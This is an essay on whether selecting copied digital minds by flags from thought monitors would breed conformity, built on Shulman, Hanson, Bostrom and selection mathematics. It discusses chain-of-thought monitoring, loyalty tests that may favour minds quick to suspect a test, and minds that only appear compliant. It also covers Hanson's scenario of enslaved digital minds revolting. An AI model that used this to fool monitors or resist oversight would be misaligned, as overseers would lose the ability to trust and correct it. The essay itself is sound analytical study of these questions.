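# Would overseeing the thoughts of copied digital minds select for conformity?

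## What does it mean to select minds by whether their thoughts are flagged?

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software, either an emulation, which reproduces the workings of a particular human brain, or an AI system with no human original. Software is easy to copy, so whoever runs digital minds has to decide which of them to copy and how many times. Suppose the same people can also read the minds' thoughts, and make fewer copies of any mind whose thoughts alarm them. The population might then fill up with minds that rarely think anything alarming, and lose many that were merely curious or inclined to disagree, even though nobody had altered any individual mind. No study devoted to this possibility seems to exist, though parts of it are discussed in evolutionary biology, philosophy and writing about AI.

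Suppose a company rents out a digital worker for chemical research and keeps two saved versions of it. Both complete the same number of projects equally well. When the first version gets stuck, it considers odd hypotheses, such as that the textbook mechanism is wrong, or that swapping one group of atoms would make the compound react faster and poison more people. The second keeps to the manual. A monitoring program reads the thoughts of both and flags whatever looks like planning for harm. It flags the first version more often, mostly by mistake. Every quarter the company orders new copies and favours the version with fewer flags. Eventually most of its workers are copies of the second version, though the remaining copies of the first are as curious as before.

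A lineage is all the copies that descend from one saved version. A generation is one round of deciding which versions to copy and how often, and here each round lasts a quarter. Thought oversight means inspecting what a mind is thinking rather than what it does. A flag is a mark that the overseer puts on a mind because of a thought, correctly or by mistake, and the flag rate is the chance that the overseer flags a mind within one generation. Suppose, for illustration, that the flag rate is 2% for the curious lineage and 0.5% for the cautious one. With a thousand copies of each, the overseer would flag about twenty curious workers a quarter and about five cautious ones. How quickly such a gap would change the workforce has to be calculated from how the lineages grow.

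Selecting minds by flags might spread conformist cognition, which is thinking that stays close to what the overseer or the majority already accepts. It might also make cognitive diversity disappear, which is how much the minds in a population differ in what they consider, how they reason and what they conclude. A population can have little diversity without being conformist. For example, a workforce copied from one bold dissenter would have very little cognitive diversity, even if every member disagreed with the overseer about everything. Heavy copying of a few winners narrows a population whatever the winners are like, but flags may push that narrowing toward conformity.

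### Why anyone would inspect thoughts

There are serious reasons to look inside computers. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, point out that someone could create, imprison and mistreat a digital mind without any sign of it outside the machine. They suggest that digital minds may need something like the services that protect children from abuse. An AI might also create other minds within its own thinking and abuse them there, which they call "mind crime", and a regulator who watched only outward behaviour would miss it entirely. They add that misaligned AIs (those whose goals conflict with what people intended) and AIs with criminal aims may need close surveillance.

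Biological weapons are another reason to oversee thoughts. Bostrom and Shulman argue that if these weapons are held back partly because few people know how to make them, unrestricted access to AI help could be an unacceptable risk unless other safeguards exist. A mind that has privately worked out a design already has that scarce knowledge, and an overseer might well prefer to catch it at that stage.

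Bostrom and Shulman also describe a digital inspector that gets full access to a private machine, reports whether criminal activity is going on, and then discards its memory of everything else. (They cite earlier work by Shulman and by the economist Robin Hanson, both of whom also made predictions about how alike copied minds would become.) Such an inspector might protect privacy very well, but it would not prevent selection, because whoever decides which minds to copy needs only the inspector's yes or no.

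### Selection and self-censorship

Selection changes a population because some types get more copies than others. No individual has to change, or even be aware of anything. This differs from self-censorship, the usual worry about surveillance, in which a mind steers away from certain thoughts because it knows or suspects that someone is watching.

Selection works even on molecules, which have no awareness. In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reviewed test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and his colleagues in which strands of RNA replicated with the help of an enzyme. Under normal conditions, the ordinary strand and a mutant both doubled every 1.0 minutes. When the experimenters added a chemical that interferes with RNA synthesis, the ordinary strand took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0, so the mutant's share could only rise. Thought oversight would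 play the part of the chemical for the two research workers, who also do equally well until someone counts their flags.

Reassuring the workers would address self-censorship but not selection. If the company sincerely promised never to punish anyone for a thought, and the workers believed it, self-censorship would fade. But the company would still use the flags to decide each quarter which workers to copy. The promise might even speed up the selection, since a curious worker who stops holding back will probably collect more flags. If the company instead kept reading thoughts but ignored the flags when ordering copies, the selection would end at once, though nervous workers might go on censoring themselves for years.

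Self-censorship and selection can reinforce each other. A worker that censors itself lowers its own flag rate, and if the habit passes to its copies, selection will favour it. The resulting minds might be conformist or might only appear so, which is a separate problem. Oversight can also harm a mind directly. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey of 67 experts, mentions monitoring among the safety measures that could harm digital minds. Selection is a different concern because it could occur even if the monitoring harmed no one.

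According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, philosophers disagree about whether selection can explain why an individual has the traits it has, or only facts about populations. The research company illustrates the narrower view. A given worker is cautious because the saved version it came from was cautious, and the flags explain only why most of the workforce is cautious.

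### The four premises

Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ, different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and fitness is heritable, so that parents who contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring who do too. He stressed that these conditions don't require any particular mechanism of inheritance, so traits could be passed on through culture as well as genes.

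Others have since carried the conditions over to AI. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) finds variation among AI agents in their algorithms, data and computing resources, and inheritance in the fact that new systems can build on previous versions. Agents that are more accurate, cheaper or better at preserving themselves are then more likely to replace the rest. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) draws on that work and expects competition among developers to settle which characteristics become common. A clean record of thoughts could be one more such characteristic. For it to make a population more conformist, four things have to be true:

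1. Success decides copying. The people in charge make more copies of the versions that do well by their measure.
2. Flags reduce copying. A flag counts against a version when they decide.
3. Curiosity or dissent raises the flag rate.
4. Copies inherit these traits.

Of these rules for copying, success is the easiest to believe. Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, an essay about detailed simulations of human beings, describes people who copy themselves hundreds of times to try different approaches to a problem, "then keep only the most successful version" and multiply that one. Bostrom and Shulman worry about a nastier variant, in which an unusually compliant individual copies itself into an enormous exploited underclass because compliance is in demand. Customers would then already be selecting for an agreeable temperament, even without an overseer.

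Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* sketches a different arrangement, in which digital people have full legal rights and decide for themselves whether to make copies, as long as they can guarantee each copy a reasonably long life on a server. Which minds get copied would then depend largely on money. A curious mind with savings could copy itself even if its thoughts were often flagged, unless the flags also lost it work.

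Flags would affect how minds are copied only if some institution adopted a rule linking the two, knowingly or not. Bostrom and Shulman propose an inspector that reports crimes, and it could catch them without anyone rationing copies by the number of reports. But even a weak link might be enough to select among minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a counterexample to Lewontin's conditions by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which two variants leave the same number of offspring but the population still evolves because one reproduces twice as fast. So even if a flag only delayed a mind's copying by a week while someone reviewed the case, without reducing its number of copies, its lineage would still fall behind.

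The argument also doesn't depend on a shortage of computers. Lewontin observed that selection occurs between two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use, if they divide at different rates. But spare hardware could make the outcome less severe, because the curious lineage could keep growing in absolute numbers while its share of the population shrank. The cautious lineage would replace it entirely only if something capped the total population or deleted members of the losing lineage. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, thinks computing power is unlikely to be a hard limit on how many digital minds there are.

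Whether curiosity leads to flags is an empirical question, because the overseer is looking for weapons or abused minds, not curiosity. Odd hypotheses may themselves set off the monitor, as in the chemistry case, and then there is causal selection against curiosity. But perhaps the curious version also has a blunt vocabulary, and the monitor reacts to the words. Curiosity would then decline only because it occurs alongside the blunt vocabulary. Biologists call this hitchhiking, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Godfrey-Smith would not count it as selection on the accompanying trait at all. The workforce ends up the same either way, but the remedy differs. A monitor that ignored blunt words would protect the curious lineage in the hitchhiking case, but would not help if the odd hypotheses themselves caused the flags.

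A copy begins as an exact duplicate, so it inherits the original's traits, at least at first. Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* describes a scenario in which each digital person initially thinks just like the human original, and then their experiences and thinking styles diverge. How much this divergence matters depends on which version the company copies. If it always copies the saved version, each new worker starts out exactly as cautious or as curious as the first, but if it copies workers after years on the job, those traits may have changed.

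If copies tend to change in a consistent direction, that change can cancel the effect of selection. The philosopher Samir Okasha, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, allows for populations in which selection is real but a bias in transmission exactly offsets it, so nothing evolves. For instance, cautious workers might get more copies every quarter, while a steady fraction of those copies become curious after a few months of working on strange problems.

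Inheritance is less certain when AI systems design their successors instead of simply copying themselves. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) represents this process as movement along a branching tree of possible programs. In the model, fitness does not have to rise over time, though it does if either of two further conditions holds. The model is very simple (lineages cannot merge or reuse each other's code, and AIs do not respond to what humans do), so we can conclude little from it about real systems. But it does give a reason not to assume that a designer whose thoughts are rarely flagged will build successors whose thoughts are rarely flagged.

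### Do any digital minds exist?

Emulated people do not exist, and Cold Takes says they "certainly aren't possible today". There is more dispute about AI systems, some of it over definitions. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system with a capacity for subjective experience. The experts they surveyed in early 2025 gave a median probability of 90% that such minds are possible in principle, 20% that one would exist by 2030, and 50% that one would exist by 2050. The experts thought brain simulations were the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience, but that the first digital minds would probably be products of machine learning. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably contained too many people who already found digital minds plausible or important, so the figures may be too high.

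Shiller identifies digital minds by traits that an observer can check, rather than by experience: stable goals, a coherent personality, an ability to handle an open-ended environment, an ability to learn and change, and general intelligence or creativity. A system need not have all five. By this looser standard, there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s, though Shiller calls them "largely hypothetical" for now. Bostrom and Shulman say only that it is not obvious whether present or near-term AIs are conscious to some degree.

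The selection argument does not depend on whether digital minds are conscious. RNA in a test tube undergoes selection, and nobody supposes that it is conscious. Consciousness would, however, change what is at stake for the minds that get fewer copies, and perhaps what anyone owes them.

This kind of selection already happens in part. Many current AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought, and their developers can read it. A developer who compares several candidate versions of a model, drops one because its reasoning looks troubling and releases another to the public is doing something close to what the research company does each quarter. It is hard to say what counts as a copy here, since, as Shiller notes, one model on one cluster of processors might hold conversations for a hundred different virtual friends. A lineage's share of the conversations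 may be a better measure of its success than the number of saved files.

The resemblance is limited in two ways. A chain of thought is text that the model produces, and it may omit much of the computation behind the answer. Developers also do much of their work by training, which alters the model itself, so a difference between successive releases need not come from selection among versions.

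## What have writers on copied minds predicted about uniformity?

Most of the detailed predictions about copied minds concern emulations. Carl Shulman, Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom all thought that competition could fill a population with copies of whichever minds did best, though they disagreed about how alike the survivors would be. They wrote about wages, loyalty and the survival of human values rather than flagged thoughts, but they worked out who might do the copying, what the copiers would select for, and what they might lose by it.

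### Breeding for output and testing for loyalty

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) notes that people work much better at some moments than at others, since tiredness, distraction and boredom lower output. The owner of an emulation could save its state regularly and find the moment when it was at its best. For each short task, the owner would make a new copy from that moment, let it do the task, and delete it. For a longer job, the emulation would first learn what the job required, and the owner would then save it again and divide the work among copies of that version. Shulman guesses that this could multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour, though it would require deleting enormous numbers of short-lived minds.

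He expects larger gains from training. Experimenters could give thousands or millions of copies of one emulation different kinds of education, test them all, build the template for the next generation from the best performers, and delete the rest to free up computers. They could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Most alterations would probably leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make it more productive. In this process, which emulations get copied depends almost entirely on performance, and each generation inherits the winners' traits because it starts out as copies of them.

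Shulman's second use for the same methods is to produce emulations whose motives others can trust. Since copies begin with the saved version's loyalties, someone could put a batch of them through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and observe their software directly, until their loyalties were clear. The copies' values might still change with experience, so Shulman suggests that each worker could agree to be deleted after a limited time. A fresh copy of the saved version would then take its place.

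If the chemical company did this, it would replace its quarterly flag counts with one long examination of both saved versions, then choose one and keep restoring it. That could be much harsher on the curious version. Suppose the examination consists of a hundred independent staged situations, and that in each one the curious version has a 2% chance of setting off the monitor and the cautious version a 0.5% chance, which were the chances for a whole quarter in the earlier example. The cautious version would avoid every flag about 61% of the time, and the curious version about 13% of the time. A longer examination would increase the ratio between these two figures. Restoring the chosen version would also keep cautious workers from becoming curious on the job.

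Shulman thus supports most of the premise that flags reduce copying, at least for jobs that require trust. He doesn't say whether curious minds would do worse on his tests. A loyal mind may also be curious and hold unusual ideas about subjects such as chemistry.

### One observer for every resident

Shulman calls a group of emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Its leaders could copy one tested version billions of times to staff "an ideologically uniform military, bureaucracy, and police force". There might be one such copy for each of the other residents, and regular resets would keep the copies' ideology from drifting. Shulman thinks a government could use this force to prohibit weapons of mass destruction, uphold a liberal democratic constitution, or create a permanent totalitarian state.

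In this forecast, only the police are uniform. The residents could stay as varied as before, unless police reports affected who got copied. Shulman comes close to this because he has the police enforce rules on the reproduction of emulations, among other jobs, but he doesn't suggest rationing copies according to what residents think.

If someone did start selecting minds by their thoughts, uniform overseers might still make the selection worse. Overseers who descend from one saved version will tend to misread the same thoughts. If a resident's dark jokes alarm one overseer, they'll probably alarm the rest, so moving to another district won't help.

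Under Shulman's scheme for enforcing treaties, two nations that distrusted each other would form joint inspection teams from copies of each side's lineage. The teams would test every citizen for violations, send only short public messages, and regularly revert to saved states so that the inspectors could not carry away secrets. Each inspector would have its own way to raise the alarm. This makes a real violation harder to hide, but it probably also produces more false alarms, because a single nervous inspector can trigger one.

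Shulman's explanation for why anyone would end up living like this is mostly economic. Owners would keep making copies until wages fell to roughly the cost of the hardware. Even a modest productivity advantage would then let one lineage outbid the others for computers, and emulations that objected to being deleted might no longer be able to afford to exist. A government could forbid the practice, but a rival that allowed it might double its economy every few weeks. Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight, because they would simply replace lost copies. Shulman imagines a war in which the attacker wins but loses 90% of its own population, which a society of individuals would regard as a disaster.

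He also doesn't think the necessary attitudes are especially rare. He cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the original body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Whoever chose the first people to scan could select for such views as well as talent, before any emulation existed.

### Would so much loyalty pay?

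Hanson replied to Shulman in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He accepts that minds with shared values can coordinate better, but doubts that competition would favour sharing on such a scale. Species and organisations, he observes, tend to achieve close agreement in small units and much less in large ones. The parts of a single brain have more integrated values than a family does, and a firm has more integrated values than a nation. As the parts of a large system adapt to local circumstances, their values may change too, and it could be expensive to find and remove the differences. (Cheap thought oversight would weaken this objection, since finding such differences is one of the things it could do.)

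He also thinks that a workforce made only of short-lived copies of one version would innovate much less. Copies that adapt to different tasks learn different things and may be hard to merge into one mind. An employer who insisted on a single template might have to choose the copy that was best on average, and that copy could be much worse at each task than the one that had specialized in it.

Hanson's comment on the loyalty tests bears most directly on curiosity. He argues that genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped people for loyal teams, and that people already seem well adapted to them. Making minds still more loyal would probably weaken some other trait, perhaps "mental agility". If that is right, a loyalty test would tend to screen out agile minds even though the examiners had nothing against them. But Hanson offers this as a conjecture about why the market would stop short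 of extreme loyalty, and he gives no measurements.

Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade could more easily provide most of the gains that Shulman wants. Farmers who couldn't get enough food from their land have long faced starvation, and more efficient farmers often displaced them, but none of this required farmers to be devoted to one another. An emulation could agree before copying itself that the copy would start with certain resources and die when it could no longer pay. Hanson admits that this would select for minds that peacefully accept such deals, though probably much less strongly than a superorganism would have to select for devotion.

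This is a good reply to the claim that a competitive market would produce superorganisms by itself, but it is less reassuring about a regulator. A government that required a clean record of thoughts before it licensed a copy wouldn't need to wait for loyalty to become profitable, and might accept some loss of agility in exchange for safety. It might not be able to keep this up, though, because Shulman's argument about rival nations applies here too. A country that stopped copying its best chemists might fall behind one that kept copying them.

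Hanson expects some uniformity. In a note added to the post, he says that all the workers who do a certain range of tasks may be copies of the same intensively trained emulation, and that these copies would find it somewhat easier to share values. He sees no particular reason for this to lead to much more coordination on larger scales.

### An economy drawn from a thousand people

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, uses standard results from economics and other fields to predict the economy that emulations would create, assuming that emulations are cheap, markets are competitive and regulation is light. In this economy, most wages would go to the thousand most productive clans, each made up of all the copies of one original human. These clans would go by single names, such as "John", and would discriminate against less common clans.

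Hanson expects them to be exceptional, though, and compares them with billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. He predicts that they would be unusually smart, conscientious, agreeable and religious, because he links these traits with productivity. He also expects them to flatter their bosses more than people do now, and criticise them less. So if a future population of digital minds were agreeable, that alone would not show that flags had made it so.

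Hanson also predicts some demand for variety in this economy. Work teams would be similar in traits such as age but would combine different sources of information and styles of thinking. Employers would want productivity to vary little among workers but a lot among trainees. This makes sense if one outstanding trainee can be copied into a million workers and the failures need not be copied at all. A company that rejected trainees whose thoughts were flagged often might lose the unusual one whose copies would have been worth the most.

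Emulations in *The Age of Em* have several ways to look into one another's minds. Two of them could read each other's surface thoughts by putting matching areas of their brains into matching states. Team members allow this among themselves but hide their thoughts from outsiders. Police copies study private information and report only violations of the law, much like the inspector that Bostrom and Shulman later proposed. Emulations also agree to enter simulations that they can't tell from reality, so anyone in an unusual situation suspects a simulation and becomes especially loyal and reliable. An examiner who used Shulman's staged situations and copied the best performers might therefore be selecting those who were quickest to suspect a test.

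In his own chapter summaries, Hanson says that the number of copies depends on productivity, and that copies inherit the original's memories and mental habits. He doesn't say that the number depends on what an observer finds in a mind's thoughts, or that curious minds would alarm observers more. He does say that strong global regulation of copying could prevent the low-wage economy he describes, but that it would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. A government capable of rationing copies might therefore already have much of what it needs to watch minds.

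### Selection, variety and drift

In a later essay, *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson asks separately how strong selection among cultures would be, how much cultures would vary, and how much each would drift. He uses "drift" for changes within a whole culture, such as in its norms and status markers, while Shulman used it for a single copy's ideology moving away from its saved version. Hanson thinks modern human cultures drift quickly, face weak selection and have become too similar, so they have plausibly been moving away from what works. He suspects that one result is falling fertility, which would shrink the population and eventually halt innovation.

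Digital minds would probably face much stronger selection. If regulation allowed it, people could make new minds faster than the economy could grow, wages would fall to subsistence, and poverty or war could destroy a badly adapted culture. Hanson thinks cheap communication, specialisation and crowded cities would favour a single world culture, but the change from humans to digital minds would require many new customs, and different groups might adopt different ones. Allowing for the faster pace of everything else, he sees no reason for the natural rate of drift to be very different.

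Strong selection need not make everyone alike, at least if it acts on many cultures. Hanson wants this kind of selection. He argues that people who deal with one another can't easily adopt different basic norms, so better norms spread mainly when one culture does better than another. Flags would instead select among lineages within a culture. If one overseer applied the same standard everywhere, it could also make cultures more alike, leaving less variation for competition between them to select from.

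Hanson expects people to impose strong control on digital minds, at least for a while, out of hostility and fear of misalignment. The minds might be "effectively enslaved" and so unable to form cultures with their own norms. Human and digital culture would then both keep drifting until the minds revolted, and he considers this a neglected downside of AI safety efforts. He would let digital minds change their cultures and values in roughly the same ways, and roughly as much, as humans would have without them.

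The essay suggests that dissent would almost certainly raise the flag rate if an owner feared a revolt, because that owner would look for dissent on purpose. The owner in the chemistry example is looking for poisoners and catches curious workers by mistake. However, the essay doesn't discuss reading thoughts, and enslavement could suppress new cultures even if every lineage received the same number of copies.

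### What competition might remove without an overseer

Hanson's case for letting digital cultures change depends partly on the idea that stronger selection would help them. Bostrom is more worried about what selection would remove. Shulman cites Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) for the warning that unrestrained competition among emulations could largely eliminate happiness, conscious experience and humour. Shulman describes one way this might happen, in which a few lineages adopt an alteration that makes emulations more productive but risks insanity or changed values. The others may then have to adopt it too or become unable to pay for their hardware. Curiosity could disappear in the same way if minds without it earned more.

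In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers a future in which no single power is in charge, according to *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's summary of part of the book. AI minds might then live much like slaves, and selection might favour those that like it. Selection would probably also favour emulations that are enthusiastic about work, though it isn't obvious that they would be happy working all the time. In the long run, minds might not be conscious if consciousness were not the most effective way to earn wages.

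The summary also describes how minds could become less distinct even if none is copied more than another. Artificial minds might outsource many parts of their thinking, and so differ less and less as individuals. Two lineages with very different originals could become similar because both used the same service for their reasoning. Thought oversight might encourage this, since a mind worried about flags could leave risky questions to a service the overseer had already approved.

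Bostrom's point that evolution doesn't guarantee progress applies to curiosity too. Humans evolved curiosity under one set of conditions, and it may not survive selection under another. In these passages Bostrom supplies the premises that successful minds are copied more and that copies inherit their originals' successful traits. But he describes selection by the labour market, and doesn't ask whether a curious mind would be more likely to alarm an overseer.

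One commenter below the summary called it fanciful to select for people who would donate everything to an employer. The commenter argued that the relevant trait in a low-wage economy is willingness to create copies that earn low wages, and that employers needn't give up much to get this trait if a large fraction of people have it.

The same reasoning applies to caution. Suppose the chemical company has a thousand candidates to copy, their skill follows a bell curve, and skill is unrelated to caution. On average, the most skilled of the thousand will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. If the company considers only cautious candidates, that figure will be about 3.0 if half of the thousand are cautious and about 1.5 if only ten are. A company could therefore insist on caution while losing almost no skill if cautious candidates were plentiful, unless the most skilled chemists also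 tended to be the curious ones.

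## How quickly would flags change which minds are copied?

A small difference in flag rates changes a population slowly, but the change compounds. The rates assumed earlier were 2% per generation for the curious lineage and 0.5% for the cautious one. If the two start out equally common, the curious lineage falls to about 18% of the workforce after 100 generations and about 0.05% after 500. Biologists use the same arithmetic for competing microbes. These figures are only an illustration, because nobody has measured the flag rates for digital minds.

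### The growth of two lineages

Suppose each member of a lineage would normally get b copies in the next generation, where b reflects how productive the version is. If the overseer flags a fraction f of the members, and flagged members get no copies, the lineage grows by a factor of b(1 − f). With b at 1.1 and f at 2%, a thousand workers become 1,078.

To compare two lineages, divide one growth factor by the other. If R(0) is the ratio of their numbers at the start, the ratio after T generations is:

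R(T) = R(0) × [b₁(1 − f₁) / b₂(1 − f₂)]^T

The chemical company's two versions are equally productive and start out equally common, so b cancels and R(0) is 1. Each generation multiplies the ratio of curious to cautious workers by 0.98/0.995, or about 0.985. After 100 generations the ratio is about 0.22, so the curious share is 0.22/1.22, or 18%. If the company copied workers quarterly and kept its workforce at 2,000, it would have about 360 curious workers after 100 generations (25 years) and one after 500 generations (125 years).

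Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, gives the same rule for two asexual types that reproduce in separate generations. He adds that the types' relative growth must not depend on how crowded the population is or on how common each type is. The second condition would fail if curious minds became more valuable as they became rarer.

The first condition could easily fail too. Suppose the company had no limit on hardware and b was 1.1 for both versions. After 100 generations it would have about 1.8 million curious workers and 8.3 million cautious ones, and the curious share would still be 18%. If it instead stopped copying and deleting workers once it had 100,000, it would reach that number after about 47 generations, and the curious share would stay at about a third. Chevin describes a similar case in which selection fades as a population fills its environment.

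A flagged mind may lose only some of its copies. If it loses a fraction c of them, the growth factor becomes b(1 − cf). When c is a tenth, the curious lineage takes about ten times as long to fall to any given share as it would if flagged minds lost all their copies. So if a real institution only trimmed a flagged version's allocation, the effect would be hard to see within ten or twenty rounds.

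A yeast strain can decline at a similar pace. *Mutator dynamics in sexual and asexual experimental populations of yeast* reports experiments in which normal yeast competed with mutators, strains that mutate unusually often. Among asexual yeast with a single set of chromosomes, the mutators had a disadvantage of about 3.1% per generation, roughly twice that of the curious lineage, and approached extinction in about 150 generations. The researchers estimated this disadvantage from the decline itself and call the estimate very crude, so the example illustrates the formula but doesn't test it. In yeast with two sets of chromosomes, the mutators had an advantage instead and came close to taking over in seven of ten populations, so the same trait can spread or decline depending on what else an organism carries.

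An outside auditor could estimate the strength of selection in a similar way. *Mixed Wolbachia infections resolve rapidly during in vitro evolution* applies the ratio formula to two strains of bacteria living in fruit-fly cells. The logarithm of their ratio, plotted against time, should form a straight line whose slope gives the strength of selection. An auditor could make the same plot from the company's copying records, without reading anyone's thoughts. But the slope alone wouldn't show whether the curious workers were losing because of flags or because they got less done. The auditor would also need to know their productivity.

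The formula also treats flag rates as constant, but an overseer might be lenient for years and then crack down. According to *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, a lineage's long-run success depends on the geometric mean of its growth over the generations, which is calculated by multiplying the growth factors instead of adding them. Occasional crackdowns therefore reduce a lineage's long-run growth more than a constant flag rate with the same average. For example, if the overseer flags no curious workers for nineteen generations and 40% of them in the twentieth, the average is still 2%. But if this pattern repeats, the curious share after 100 generations is about 11%, instead of 18% with a constant rate.

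A lineage can also die out even if its disadvantage shrinks toward zero. In one of the paper's examples, a lineage's size is multiplied by t/(t + 1) at each time t while its rival stays the same size. Its disadvantage gets smaller every generation, but its share still approaches zero. An overseer who gradually made fewer mistakes about curious minds might therefore improve too slowly to keep them from dying out. But if the company's overseer halved the gap in flag rates every ten generations, the curious share would level off at about 44%.

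### How productive would the curious lineage have to be?

The two lineages keep their shares if their growth factors are equal:

b₁(1 − f₁) = b₂(1 − f₂)

The curious lineage therefore keeps pace with the cautious one when b₁/b₂ is 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015. To do so, it must be about 1.5% more productive, completing roughly 203 projects for every 200 the cautious lineage completes. If it were 3% more productive, it would outgrow the cautious lineage despite the flags and make up about 81% of the workforce after 100 generations.

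That is a small lead. A version that considers odd hypotheses might well have it in research but not in routine work such as checking invoices. Under the formula, curious workers would have the advantage in some jobs and cautious ones in others, even with the same overseer and flag rates. The formula also assumes that the company notices the difference in output. If managers can't tell a 1.5% difference from luck, but can count flags exactly, they may treat the two versions as equally productive when they order copies. The curious lineage would then decline even though its work was worth more.

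### Longer records

Flag rates of 2% and 0.5% could come from a monitor that almost never makes a mistake about any single thought. If the chance of a flag is p for each thought, and the overseer inspects N thoughts in a generation, then the chance that every thought passes is (1 − p)^N. The flag rate is the chance that at least one does not:

f = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The calculation is the same as for the examination with a hundred staged situations, but N could now be far larger. A quarter has about 7.8 million seconds, so a mind that had one thought every eight seconds, day and night, would have about a million thoughts. Suppose the monitor flags one in a million of the curious version's thoughts and one in ten million of the cautious version's. The flag rates for the quarter are then 63% for the curious version and 9.5% for the cautious one.

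| Generations | Curious share with flag rates of 2% and 0.5% | Curious share with flag rates of 63% and 9.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 49.6% | 28.9% |
| 5 | 48.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 46.2% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 18% | effectively zero |
| 500 | 0.05% | effectively zero |

With these flag rates, the curious lineage would have to be about 2.5 times as productive as the cautious one to break even. Curiosity alone would rarely make a researcher that much more productive than an equally skilled colleague.

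Computer scientists who breed solutions to problems use takeover time to measure the strength of selection. *On the Influence of Selection Operators on Performances in Cellular Genetic Algorithms* (2008) defines it as how long the best solution needs to fill the whole population when only selection is operating, so a shorter time means stronger selection. If the company's 2,000 workers start out evenly divided between the cautious and curious lineages, the cautious lineage takes about 500 generations to replace all but one of the curious workers at the lower flag rates, and about nine at the higher ones.

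Under a rule that gives flagged workers no copies, how much selection has happened depends on how many thoughts the overseer has inspected in total. The company wouldn't change the pace much by reviewing its workers less often or copying them every day. A daily generation contains about a ninetieth as many thoughts as a quarterly one, so the flag rate per generation is about ninety times lower, and the result after a quarter is nearly the same. But minds that ran a thousand times faster could go through 25 years of selection in about nine days, if the overseer kept up with them.

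All this assumes that flags are independent. If a curious worker tends to have alarming thoughts in clusters, perhaps while working on one strange reaction, the same number of flags will fall on fewer workers, and more of them will finish the quarter with a clean record. The result depends just as much on the rule that a single flag disqualifies a worker, which becomes much harsher as the overseer reads more thoughts. Reading more wouldn't make selection so much harsher if the overseer compared flags per thought or ignored the first few.

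A lineage can also avoid flags either by having fewer alarming thoughts per million or by having fewer thoughts overall. Both have the same effect in the formula, so a rule against any flag would also favour minds that think less.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) suggests that selection for brevity can reduce accuracy. The researchers gave arithmetic problems to populations of 20 AI agents that differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to a language model. When an agent went bankrupt, they replaced it with a slightly rewritten copy of a successful one. In one version of the market, agents paid for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote, but paid nothing for a wrong answer. Over 25 rounds, average output fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The surviving prompts included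 instructions such as "Silence is mandatory".

Nobody told the agents about the payment rule or gave them feedback, so they weren't trying to save tokens. Brief agents survived, and in this model they were usually wrong. A chemical company would probably notice that its chemistry had stopped working, and would order fewer copies of workers that barely thought. It would have more trouble noticing if the workers had stopped thinking about things nobody checks.

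### The Price equation

So far there have been only two types of mind, and each kept its flag rate forever. Real minds would vary by degrees and might change. The Price equation, named after George Price, describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is a mind's score on some trait, such as how often it considers hypotheses that contradict the textbook, and Δz̄ is the change in the population's average score. The mind's relative fitness, w, is the number of copies it gets divided by the average number. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which is negative if minds with high scores tend to get fewer copies. Δz is the average score of a mind's copies minus the mind's own score, and E(w Δz) is the average of this difference, weighted by how many copies each mind gets. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) calls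 the first term selection and the second transmission.

In the two-lineage example, let z be 1 for a curious worker and 0 for a cautious one, so that the average of z is the curious share. In the first generation, relative fitness is about 0.992 for the curious workers and 1.008 for the cautious ones. The covariance between relative fitness and z is −0.0038, and the transmission term is zero with exact copying, so the curious share falls by 0.38 percentage points, from 50% to 49.62%. Transmission would offset this drop exactly, as in the case Okasha described, if about 0.75% of the cautious workers' copies became curious during the quarter and none of the curious workers' copies became cautious.

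Gardner also writes the selection term as the slope of fitness against the trait multiplied by the variance of the trait, so the term shrinks as the variance does. The curious lineage therefore loses 0.38 points in a generation when it makes up half of the workforce, but only about 0.015 points when it makes up 1%, so the last few curious workers disappear very slowly.

The equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it's always true but predicts nothing by itself. Predicting what will happen in 100 generations still requires knowing the flag rates and how copies change. (The same is true of the breeder's equation, a related formula for predicting how a trait responds to selection.) Gardner mentions critics who compare the equation to a footballer explaining that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other team. He replies that the equation gives a general definition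 of selection, which a model with particular assumptions can't do.

The covariance in that definition doesn't depend on anyone's reasons, so the definition also covers the case of the blunt vocabulary. Accuracy had the same kind of covariance in the token market, even though Pilgrim and colleagues never charged for errors. An overseer may sincerely and correctly say that the rules don't mention curiosity, and average curiosity may still fall.

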